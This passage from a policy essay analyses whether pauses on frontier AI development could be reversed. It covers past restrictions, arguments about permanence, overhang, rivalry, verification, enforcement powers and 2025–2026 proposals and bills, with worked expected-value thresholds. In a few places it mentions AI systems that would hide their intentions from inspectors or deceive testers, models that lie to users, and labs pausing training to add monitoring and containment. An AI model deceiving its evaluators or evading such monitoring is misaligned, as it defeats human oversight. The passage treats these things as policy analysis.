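| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy and age conditions | 4 weeks | OpenAI met the urgent conditions | Further duties, an investigation and a fine |
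| US AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Nothing | 4 months | A new administration withdrew it before companies had to comply | Older chip controls |
| US limits on H20 sales to China, 2025 | The government's discretion | About 4 months | The government granted licences during trade talks | A 15 percent payment to the government |
| Blocks on Grok in three Asian countries, 2026 | Safeguards from the company | 3 weeks or less | Governments accepted its measures and promises | Indonesia's threat to block it again |
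| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The government's discretion | 18 days | The government withdrew them after talks | Government testing before release |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments, April 2026 | A rebuilt system of review | About a month | Anthropic finished the overhaul | Certification of repaired environments |
| Anthropic's pause on risky training and hacking tests, summer 2026 | New monitoring and containment | Several weeks | Most work resumed | New monitors, with some environments still paused in late August |
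| OpenAI's pause in some training, August 2026 | Better security and monitoring | 2 weeks | Training resumed | Wider monitoring, with the largest run still on hold in mid-August |
| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models, September 2026 | A confirmed fix and more attack tests | 11 days at most | OpenAI resumed training | No internet access during training |

The three longest restrictions in the table concern facial recognition. A police force or school that goes without it loses one tool, and many people object to the technology even when it works. The other ten ended, wholly or mostly, within nine months. Blocking a popular chatbot annoys its users immediately, and a company that pauses its own training loses time to its rivals every day.

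Those ten cases don't establish that q, the chance that a pause never ends, is close to zero for frontier AI. If each had had a 20 percent chance of lasting forever, all ten would still have ended about 11 percent of the time. Even a 3 percent chance can cancel the gain from a pause, and ten cases are too few to distinguish that from a 10 percent chance. The diffusion rule also wasn't meant to be temporary.

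The ten restrictions that ended quickly are also a poor sample for predicting how long an industry-wide pause would last. Many of them took away a product that people were already using, or stopped one company while its competitors continued. An industry-wide pause would do neither, so there would be less pressure to lift it. Investors would still push for an end, but these ten cases don't show how hard they would push.

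The table gives more reason to worry that a pause would end too early. The diffusion rule and the limits on H20 sales ended because politicians' priorities changed, and Anthropic's standing commitment ended because of competition. Suppose a new government cancels the four-year pause in the running example after one year, at a cost of 1. If safety research made steady progress, the threshold is still 3.6 percent. But if researchers spent most of that year hiring people and building laboratories, and removed only 1 percent of the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.01 × 1,100), or 9.1 percent, the same as for a permanent ban.

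## Whether a long pause on frontier AI could be undone

The AI restrictions that have ended so far were short or narrow. A pause that kept a whole country, or the whole world, from building stronger models for several years would raise two doubts. Governments might never lift it, and q is the probability of that. Even if q were zero and governments lifted the pause on time, rivals, companies and their own security agencies might have changed in lasting ways.

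### Why a pause might never end

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years without setting an end date. He thought they might pass an explicit indefinite ban, extend a temporary pause, or write rules so strict that hardly anyone could build anything, which is roughly what he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States.

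Barnett expects that a pause would be extended, mainly because nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe. The system people fear most would hide its intentions even from close inspection, so a government that waited for proof could wait for decades. This is a strong objection to demanding proof, but a weaker one to requiring only a low enough probability of catastrophe, although that is also hard to show for a system that can deceive its testers.

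He also thinks a pause could become harder to end the longer it lasted. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so companies could make a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended. Governments that feared this leap might extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger.

Bostrom describes how a pause could go on forever even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. People give much more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones, like a swimmer who decides to get into cold water and balks at the edge. Suppose safety research has stopped making progress, so launching superintelligence carries a danger worth 1 whenever it happens, and each year of waiting loses benefits worth 0.3. Launching now is then better than launching next year. But officials who give half weight to everything after today count launching now as a loss of 1 and launching next year as a loss of 0.65, which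 is half of 1.3. They wait, and a year later they face the same choice. After ten years they have lost benefits worth 3 and still face the same danger.

The same thing can happen without this bias. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced it.

Bostrom thinks a pause that officials adopt for technical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that comes from a mass movement against AI, because the movement may attach a stigma to the idea of superintelligence. He thinks the danger of permanence is greatest with an international prohibition. If inspectors enforced it everywhere, development could not continue anywhere.

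### Pressure to restart

Bostrom, however, thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries about such postponement mainly where a single actor dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

Politicians and advisers in the US and China already talk this way. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relays a Reuters report that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, who told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount".

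These remarks are better evidence that governments won't start a long pause than that they would end one. A country that had adopted a long pause would already have overcome this opposition, perhaps after a frightening accident, and its voters might no longer care much about the race. But companies would lose money every month and generals would still worry about rivals, so pressure to restart would keep coming back.

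Rival states may not trust each other enough to agree to a pause or keep to it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that the United States would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that China was honouring it, or that China would stop while American firms were ahead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, argues that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a freeze. Its members once campaigned for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to design one than to get rival states to commit to it.

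Technical progress would also weaken a restriction over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, an illegal project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay in favour of a long moratorium, accepts that enforcement would have to become stricter as science advanced. Governments that want to keep AI paused for decades would therefore have to keep tightening the law, unlike California, which left its nuclear law alone.

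For these reasons Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, and possibly for quite a bit longer, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. Even people who want a very long ban don't want a permanent one. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents a monitoring regime as a way to gain time, ideally for biotechnology to make human researchers much more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this enhancement to take more than a decade.

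So q is probably small for a country that pauses while its rivals continue, and much larger for an effective worldwide ban. This only roughly fits the record in other fields. Whalers who left the international moratorium could go on hunting, but a country that left a worldwide AI ban might face an attack. According to the same website, signatories may need to use military force against a state determined to build superintelligence.

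### A pause that ends too soon

The pressures that make a permanent pause unlikely also make a pause likely to end early. Carlsmith explains why an agreement between two countries might hold anyway. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if any country rushes to build superintelligence and 10 percent if none does. A government that broke the agreement would raise its own citizens' risk of dying by 40 percentage points, so it would have good reason to comply as long as it expected the other side to.

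But this depends on both governments believing the numbers. A government that put the risk at 2 percent would have much less to lose by cheating. The belief could also fade during the pause, because a few quiet years might persuade people that the danger was exaggerated, even if researchers had made little progress. Carlsmith adds that a country could leave the pause simply because its leaders changed.

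Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds another reason such an agreement would weaken over time. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models, continue safety research and watch each other for secret work. The capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could advance. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated. After two years it would need 5.7 months, and the leader would have much less time to notice and respond.

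When there is less time to respond to cheating, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter it, and will do so only while monitoring costs less than the country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible. These durations depend on payoffs that Gan assumes and on chips continuing to accumulate, so a limit on new chips should make an agreement last longer.

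A single company may find it even harder to hold back. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that a developer must choose between a certain loss of profit and a possible catastrophe. The developer would be under strong pressure to believe that the catastrophe won't happen, especially if another company seemed ready to go ahead.

A pause can also run its full length and barely delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland estimates that if a company postpones a large training run by six weeks but continues its other research, they arrive only two or three days later. He thinks this figure is slightly too low, but the company would still recover most of the six weeks.

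### Overhang

A pause on all frontier research would delay more than that, but companies could still make up part of the time. In the 18-month scenario from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a laboratory with four times as much computing power does research twice as fast. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that paused at the start of the 18 months, and then gave research its usual half of the chips, would cover the same ground much faster:

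| Length of pause | Computing power when it ends | Time to cover the same ground | Delay compared with never pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 4 years | 256× | 2 months | 32 months |

This overhang has two effects on the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a pause. A one-year pause delays the benefits by only five months, so K is smaller than the length of the pause suggests. But the overhang also shortens the period after the restart, when researchers could study the stronger models. If that period lasted two months, officials who need three months to agree that AI has passed a dangerous milestone could not react in time.

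Gan assumes that fast AI progress isn't dangerous in itself, but Bostrom thinks an explosive advance after a pause could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. He also mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, by which time no government could control them.

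The last row of the table probably overstates the jump. Investors would have to pay for a 256-fold increase in computing power during four years in which nobody could train a stronger model. They might do so if customers wanted to use existing models much more, but otherwise they would buy fewer chips. Critics therefore can't argue that the same pause would cause both a huge overhang and a collapse in investment, because the collapse would prevent the chips needed for the overhang from being built.

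Governments can also limit the jump by capping the share of chips that goes to research after the restart, as in Gan's plan to repeat the original development path at its original pace. That works only if someone can still enforce the cap when the pause ends. If an international agreement collapses because one side cheats, both sides will want to use every chip they have. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. Carlsmith mentions a similar idea of building approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement broke down. Overhang is therefore more dangerous if a pause collapses than if it ends as planned.

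### Rivals

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and discoveries. In Gan's version of these estimates, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress this way and has less to copy as the gap closes.

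An American pause of more than a year would therefore probably give China the lead, unless China paused too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a country with more chips can regain some of a lost lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. At that speed, an American company whose rival had caught up would regain a six-month lead in about seven months if the rival copied nothing.

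That seems too optimistic, because American companies have this advantage now and are still only four to eight months ahead. Parrack accepts that China could erase much or all of the lead overnight by stealing an American model or distilling it (training a new model on its answers). He wants American laboratories to use a slower pace to improve their security. The advantage in chips also depends on export controls. The American government reversed its limits on H20 sales within months, so a plan that relies on those controls for years is risky.

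In some cases, a national restriction could make the world less safe even if it makes that country's own AI safer. Gan models two rules that slow the leading country late in development: a monthly ceiling on risk, and a rule that only older models may help build new ones. Both lower the probability that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe but raise the overall probability of one, because the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period don't have this drawback.

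A country that restarts after a pause can recover part of a lost lead, unless a rival has already used superintelligence to gain permanent military dominance. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that this trade-off might be real.

### Industry, secrecy and state power

There is much less evidence about lost staff and investment. The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which was probably too short for many researchers to leave or for investors to give up. Bostrom lists recession and general pessimism among the possible results of a longer pause. Companies would lose less if they could keep selling access to existing models, so the AI Futures Project proposes reserving most of the companies' computing power for customers. Researchers could also move to safety work. If the pause began once AI could do most software engineering, a company that had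 lost engineers could restart more easily than one in an industry that relies on human skill.

A pause is harder to undo if it moves AI work into secret or military programmes. Bostrom expects a pause that exempts national security to lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. These programmes would not become public when the civilian pause ended, and officials would by then be used to running them.

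Even an international ban with no exemptions could have the same effect, because governments might cheat. Carlsmith compares this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme at many sites for many years while it was a party to the treaty. Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but a small team improving algorithms is not.

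The most worrying lasting effect comes from enforcement, which requires some powers that could be dangerous. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a global pause is unlikely to succeed and that the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Barnett thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, because cheaper chips would let more and more people build advanced AI. He adds that the effects could outlast the regime, citing the example of East Germans, who still vote differently from other Germans decades after reunification.

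This argument is much stronger against a ban of several decades than against a pause of a few years. For a short pause, inspectors would need to watch chip factories and large data centres, which are few and expensive. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds far more frightening. He is less worried about domestic regulators, because an agency can tell companies to stop or continue without controlling any AI itself, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. He suggests spreading international oversight among several institutions and giving their powers a sunset clause.

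An end date for the pause wouldn't by itself end the powers used to enforce it, so legislators would have to put an expiry date on the inspections and surveillance as well. Governments find it hard to give up security powers, as Australia's experience with ASIO shows. The Internet Governance Project gives the example of the US government, which classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians to protect its own ability to spy.

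### What can't be undone without a pause

Continuing to develop frontier AI also has permanent effects. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because customers used them through the company. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and copy them, and the company can't get them back. OpenAI could have halted its staged release of GPT-2, but it could not have recalled the versions already out. The theft of weights is just as permanent, and Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report for the judgement that laboratories were not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state.

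A restriction on AI may therefore do less if a government waits to impose it. If models that are already public come to account for a fifth of the risk, the four-year pause in the running example removes 8 percent of the risk instead of 10, and its threshold rises from 3.6 to 4.5 percent. This is a reason to treat publication separately. A temporary hold on publishing the weights of the most capable models would still let people use them through the developer. If the hold proved unnecessary, the developer could publish the weights later, and only some months of independent use and research would be lost.

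The worst permanent effect is the catastrophe, which L already includes. Most of B would still be available after a pause, but deaths during the pause are permanent too. Amodei, for example, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. K already includes deaths during a pause, but not an enforcement apparatus that stays in place after the pause ends or a secret programme that continues.

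Such effects can change the answer a lot. Suppose the four-year pause has a 5 percent chance of leaving behind an apparatus that does permanent harm worth half of B, or 50. This adds 2.5 to the expected cost and raises the threshold from 3.6 to 5.9 percent. If a rushed restart also wastes half of the protection, the pause removes only 5 percent of the risk and the threshold is 11.8 percent. A permanent ban with the same extra cost has a threshold of 9.3 percent. So a pause that ends on time but ends badly can still need a higher probability of catastrophe than a ban does.

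### One company, one country or the whole world

The three kinds of pause that Bostrom compares carry these dangers in very different proportions.

A company that uses up its lead on safety work creates no enforcement apparatus and has almost no chance of stopping AI for good, because the pause stops being useful once a rival catches up. It also delays few benefits, since other companies keep releasing models. If such a pause cost 0.1 in the running example and removed only 1 percent of the risk, its threshold would be 0.9 percent. The main danger is that it ends too soon. Bostrom suggests that if the case for caution was very clear, the company that caught up might agree to stop as well. If a company kept pausing after others had passed it, it would be doing what Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could still publish safety research, but the remaining companies would go on creating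 the danger.

A national moratorium can last longer, but if rivals don't join it, the country will probably have to choose between restarting and losing its lead within little more than a year. For such a country, q is low as long as its leaders care about the race. It can recover most of what it loses in the first months if companies keep serving customers and improve their security. A military exemption or a campaign that turned voters against AI in general would do more lasting harm than the pause itself. The threshold is therefore lowest for a short moratorium with no secret exception, restart rules already written, and researchers ready to use the time.

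An international ban could delay frontier AI the longest and remove the most risk, but it would also be the hardest restriction to undo. A successful ban might leave no competitor whose progress would force governments to reconsider. If the ban failed, it would probably collapse suddenly, with both sides holding chips that had gone unused for years. Supporters need to explain how the ban would end in either case. Even a small chance that it would become permanent sharply raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it, before counting any lasting harm from enforcement.

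Bostrom describes a smaller agreement that avoids much of this. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. An 18-month pause would be short enough for the agreement to last in Gan's example, and would avoid most of the surveillance a decades-long ban would need. It would also leave a smaller overhang than a four-year pause, but computing power could still grow eightfold in 18 months, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on how fast development could restart.

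## How the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 would end

The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in its March 2023 open letter, but the pause did not happen. Most restrictions proposed since then have no end date. They would last until a condition is met, so their length depends on who can declare it met and on what happens if nobody does.

### Prohibitions that wait for safety

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories want governments to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it.

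The statement's signatories did not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public approves. A government that turned the statement into law could appoint a scientific panel and hold a referendum. If it copied the wording and did neither, the prohibition would continue by default, however safe the technology became.

Either condition could also remain unmet after the other was met. Voters might keep rejecting superintelligence after scientists were satisfied, as Swiss consumers did with genetically modified crops. Häggström, who wants most of the world's population to consent, would probably not see this as a fault. But this possibility makes q larger, which usually raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the prohibition.

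*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible treaty for such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors any run of more than 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

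Better algorithms would weaken the limit on training. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a run at the limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after 16 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to verify.

The halt would last until people had developed and applied proper safeguards, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. They want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. A small council avoids the whaling commission's problem of a minority that can block any change. But if both members had to agree to lift the halt, either could keep it in place alone.

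They also expect some governments to support a halt for reasons other than misaligned AI, such as preventing mass unemployment or war. Those reasons would make the agreement easier to sign but harder to end, because a government that joined to protect jobs would have little reason to let development restart once researchers knew how to align superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against much less likely disasters. But a regulator who rejects one unsafe reactor gives up only that reactor's electricity. Under the ban rule, a permanent ban on superintelligence at a probability of 10 percent is justified only if L is more than nine times B. A halt that did end after a decade or two could be justified with a smaller L, if researchers used the time well.

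### A slowdown that leads to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario rather than a draft treaty. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project calls this Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's main principles, including a ban on rapid capability jumps driven by AI systems that do AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a project member, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

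Under Plan A, AI development continues slowly. In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts about five years after the deal, and developers build superintelligence about five years after that, once they have very high confidence that it is aligned. Without that confidence, they would delay building it indefinitely.

Plan A would lose less through delay than a ten-year halt. In the running example, each year of delay is a loss of 1, so a ten-year halt loses 10. If AI at the level of top experts provides half of the benefits and arrives after five years, and the rest arrive after ten, Plan A loses 2.5 on the first half and 5 on the second, or 7.5 in total. Its threshold would then be a quarter lower than that of a full halt that removed the same share of the risk. But Plan A might remove a smaller share, because a halt would avoid the danger of operating expert-level AI in the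 meantime.

People who want a global pause don't all want it to end in the same way. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, groups Plan A with several stricter proposals in *Against SURA* (2026) and hopes that a pause would last decades. He says people could use the time to work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent, or they could "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely. Fortifying a pause deliberately raises q, and a pause meant to last indefinitely needs roughly the same probability of catastrophe to be justified as a permanent ban. Governments that join a pause should therefore find out which of these aims their partners have.

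### Rules for American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones.
- **Compute quotas.** Companies spend at least, for example, 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Officials adjust the shares as they measure how fast AI is improving.
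- **A lag.** Companies may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Each company keeps its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below about 1 percent a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can put the quotas or the lag in place, and it would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. The risk cap would come last because it needs the most preparation.

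The pause has no end date, so as written it would continue if officials never finished the replacement rules. But the group points out that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and it would be under strong pressure to do so. An American pause therefore seems more likely to end before the replacement rules are ready than to last forever.

The lag can have a low cost even without an end date. If AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful for research as a new one, and the rule changes little. If AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, the rule slows progress a lot. Suppose there is a one in four chance of fast progress and all the danger comes from it. If the rule costs 4 when progress is fast and 0.4 when it is slow, its average cost is 1.3. Removing 10 percent of the risk would then justify the rule at an average probability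 of catastrophe of 1.2 percent. A pause that removes the same share of the risk but costs 4 in either case would need a probability of 3.6 percent.

The risk cap would also loosen without a vote. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company with a good safety case could develop AI as fast as it liked, so long as it stayed under the cap. The group admits that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Both would be harder with quotas, which apply equally to every frontier company and leave less to an assessor's judgement.

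### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 to restrict AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the agency before development and get its approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

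The AI pause would end only when the government had finished its work, and companies could do little to hurry it. The 2014 pause in virus research, which also waited for a government policy, ran more than two years late. To end the AI pause, Congress would first have to fund a new department. A president who disliked AI could then prolong the pause by leaving the department's rules unwritten, while one who liked AI could shorten it by quickly issuing weak rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend more on elections than on how safe AI had become.

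The permanent ban would remain after the pause ended, so the bill's effect would then depend on which AI systems the ban covers. According to Sanders and Casar, superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues point out that some current models lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. A strict regulator might therefore apply the ban to systems that most people wouldn't call superintelligent.

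A narrower ban has a lower threshold than a ban on all advanced AI. Suppose that in the running example, 60 of the 100 in benefits require superintelligence, which also poses all the danger. Banning only superintelligence gives up 60 and is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 60/1,100, or 5.5 percent. If this bill's definition also covered weaker systems that provide another 30, the threshold would be 8.2 percent, close to the 9.1 percent for banning everything. The bill's threshold therefore depends more on its definitions than on the length of its pause.

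Even some supporters may not see the ban as permanent. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

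An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Despite this condition, the moratorium would be much like a permanent ban, which would also continue until Congress passed a law to end it. However, safety legislation would end the moratorium automatically, which gives companies that want data centres a reason to support such legislation.

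The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, contains an ordinary sunset clause. The bill would set up a programme under the energy secretary to evaluate advanced AI. According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress also passed a ban that lasted until tests showed AI to be safe, the programme could end while the ban remained, and nobody could produce the evidence for lifting it.

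### Release by default

Governments can also write restrictions that end if officials do nothing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

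This design makes q almost zero for each model and limits K. Its weakness is that the protection depends on how many evaluators the centre has. A 30-day review costs about 0.08 in the running example. If it removes 1 percent of the risk, its threshold is about 0.7 percent. If the centre finishes only half of its reviews on time, the review removes half as much risk for the same delay, and the threshold doubles to about 1.5 percent. Developers could also make the deadline harder to meet by sending incomplete information, unless the review period started only when the evaluators had everything they needed.

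The missing tests are a more serious problem than the missing staff. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Those are the dangers most relevant to catastrophe, and the deadline might always pass without a useful answer about them. Even a clear warning might not stop a release, since the centre's findings would not be binding.

Anthropic proposed a different framework eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. This power gives more protection, but the cost can grow. If officials also held back every model they had not finished testing, and the average wait became a year, the cost would be 1. The threshold would then rise to 9.1 percent, the same as for a permanent ban, unless the extra months revealed more dangers. The government could limit both problems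 by letting models be released by default after a deadline, which officials could extend if they gave specific evidence of danger. An understaffed evaluator would still let some dangerous models through.

### The endings compared

| Proposal | What it restricts | What ends it | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
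| Scher and colleagues' agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | Proper safeguards | A council led by the United States and China | The halt continues |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building data centres | A new AI safety law | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| OpenAI's framework, June 2026 | Release of the most capable models | A finished evaluation or a missed deadline | A federal evaluator, which can't block release | The developer may release the model |
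| Plan A, July 2026 | Rapid progress towards superintelligence | Very high confidence in alignment | The parties to the deal | Superintelligence waits |
| Domestic pause, August 2026 | Improving frontier models | Quotas or a lag that replace it | The US government | The pause continues |
| Quotas, lag and risk cap, August 2026 | Speed of AI development | Nothing, though officials can adjust them | The US government, with outside auditors | The rules continue |
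| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | Rules from a new agency | The agency | The pause continues |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Nothing | Congress could repeal it | The ban continues |

None of the halts in the table has an end date, so none is temporary by the House of Commons' standard. Two of them, the domestic pause proposed by the AI Futures Project and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, are temporary in a looser sense, because their wording ties them to work that a government could finish in a few years. The first is more believably temporary, since pressure from China would probably end it even if the work stalled.

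The data centre moratorium is temporary in name only, because it would last until Congress passed another act to end it. The October 2025 statement comes close to this, since nobody would be responsible for determining that its conditions were met. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement and Plan A, somebody would decide, but both require a degree of safety that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. The OpenAI framework is the only one in the table whose restriction on a given model would end if nobody acted.

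Supporters could change most of these defaults with a few words. They could add a date on which the halt ends unless legislators renew it, or require a named body to rule on the evidence every year and give reasons. Some would refuse because they think lifting a ban on superintelligence by accident is far worse than keeping it too long. If L is very large compared with B, they are right, but they should then justify the restriction with the probability of catastrophe that a permanent ban requires.

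### Building the means to pause

Other proposals would restrict nothing now. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reports that they want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The letter's central idea is that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company helped shape the wording.

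In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue more generally that governments should avoid strict rules for now but hire experts, gather information about AI companies and obtain flexible legal powers. They think these preparations would take years, so a government that waited for clear evidence of danger would start too late. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate badly in a crisis, perhaps much too harshly. Since regulations tend to stay in place once adopted, they would rather governments not commit to any before knowing what AI will be able to do.

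Preparing for a pause needs a lower probability of catastrophe than starting one because the full losses from delay occur only if the pause begins. Suppose a clear warning has a one in ten chance of arriving in the next few years. The probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if it arrives and close to zero if it doesn't, so the average today is about 2 percent. The four-year pause in the running example loses 4 through delay and removes 10 percent of the risk. If it starts today, the lower risk is worth 2.2, for a net loss of 1.8. If it starts only after a warning, the lower risk is worth 22, for a net gain of 18, or 1.8 on average given the one in ten chance of a warning.

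Suppose a pause is impossible without preparation, and preparing costs 0.05, as much as 18 days of delay. If the government would pause after half of all warnings, and pausing after a warning gains 18 on the same scale, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a warning is above 0.05/(0.5 × 18), or 0.6 percent. At that threshold, the average probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, compared with the 3.6 percent needed to justify pausing today.

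Winter and Bullock reach the same conclusion with less arithmetic. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 percent would easily justify spending public money on it. This works if the possible improvement is large but not if it is trivial, and they don't establish how much any particular measure would help.

The main objection is that preparation achieves nothing unless someone later uses it. If the government would pause after only one warning in twenty, the threshold in the example rises tenfold, to 1.1 percent, and if it would never pause, no probability is high enough to justify preparing. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. An administration with these views might build better tests and never act on them. Politicians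 could also point to the preparations as a reason not to pause.

Preparation might also be less necessary than the example assumes. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could pause domestic development now with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the pause more effective and less costly. If an unprepared pause removed 5 percent of the risk instead of 10, preparing would still be worthwhile at an average probability of about 0.2 percent. The case for preparation is stronger for an international pause. Without it, the group expects countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to convince each other that they had stopped. If they had tested equipment that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones, they could keep serving customers.

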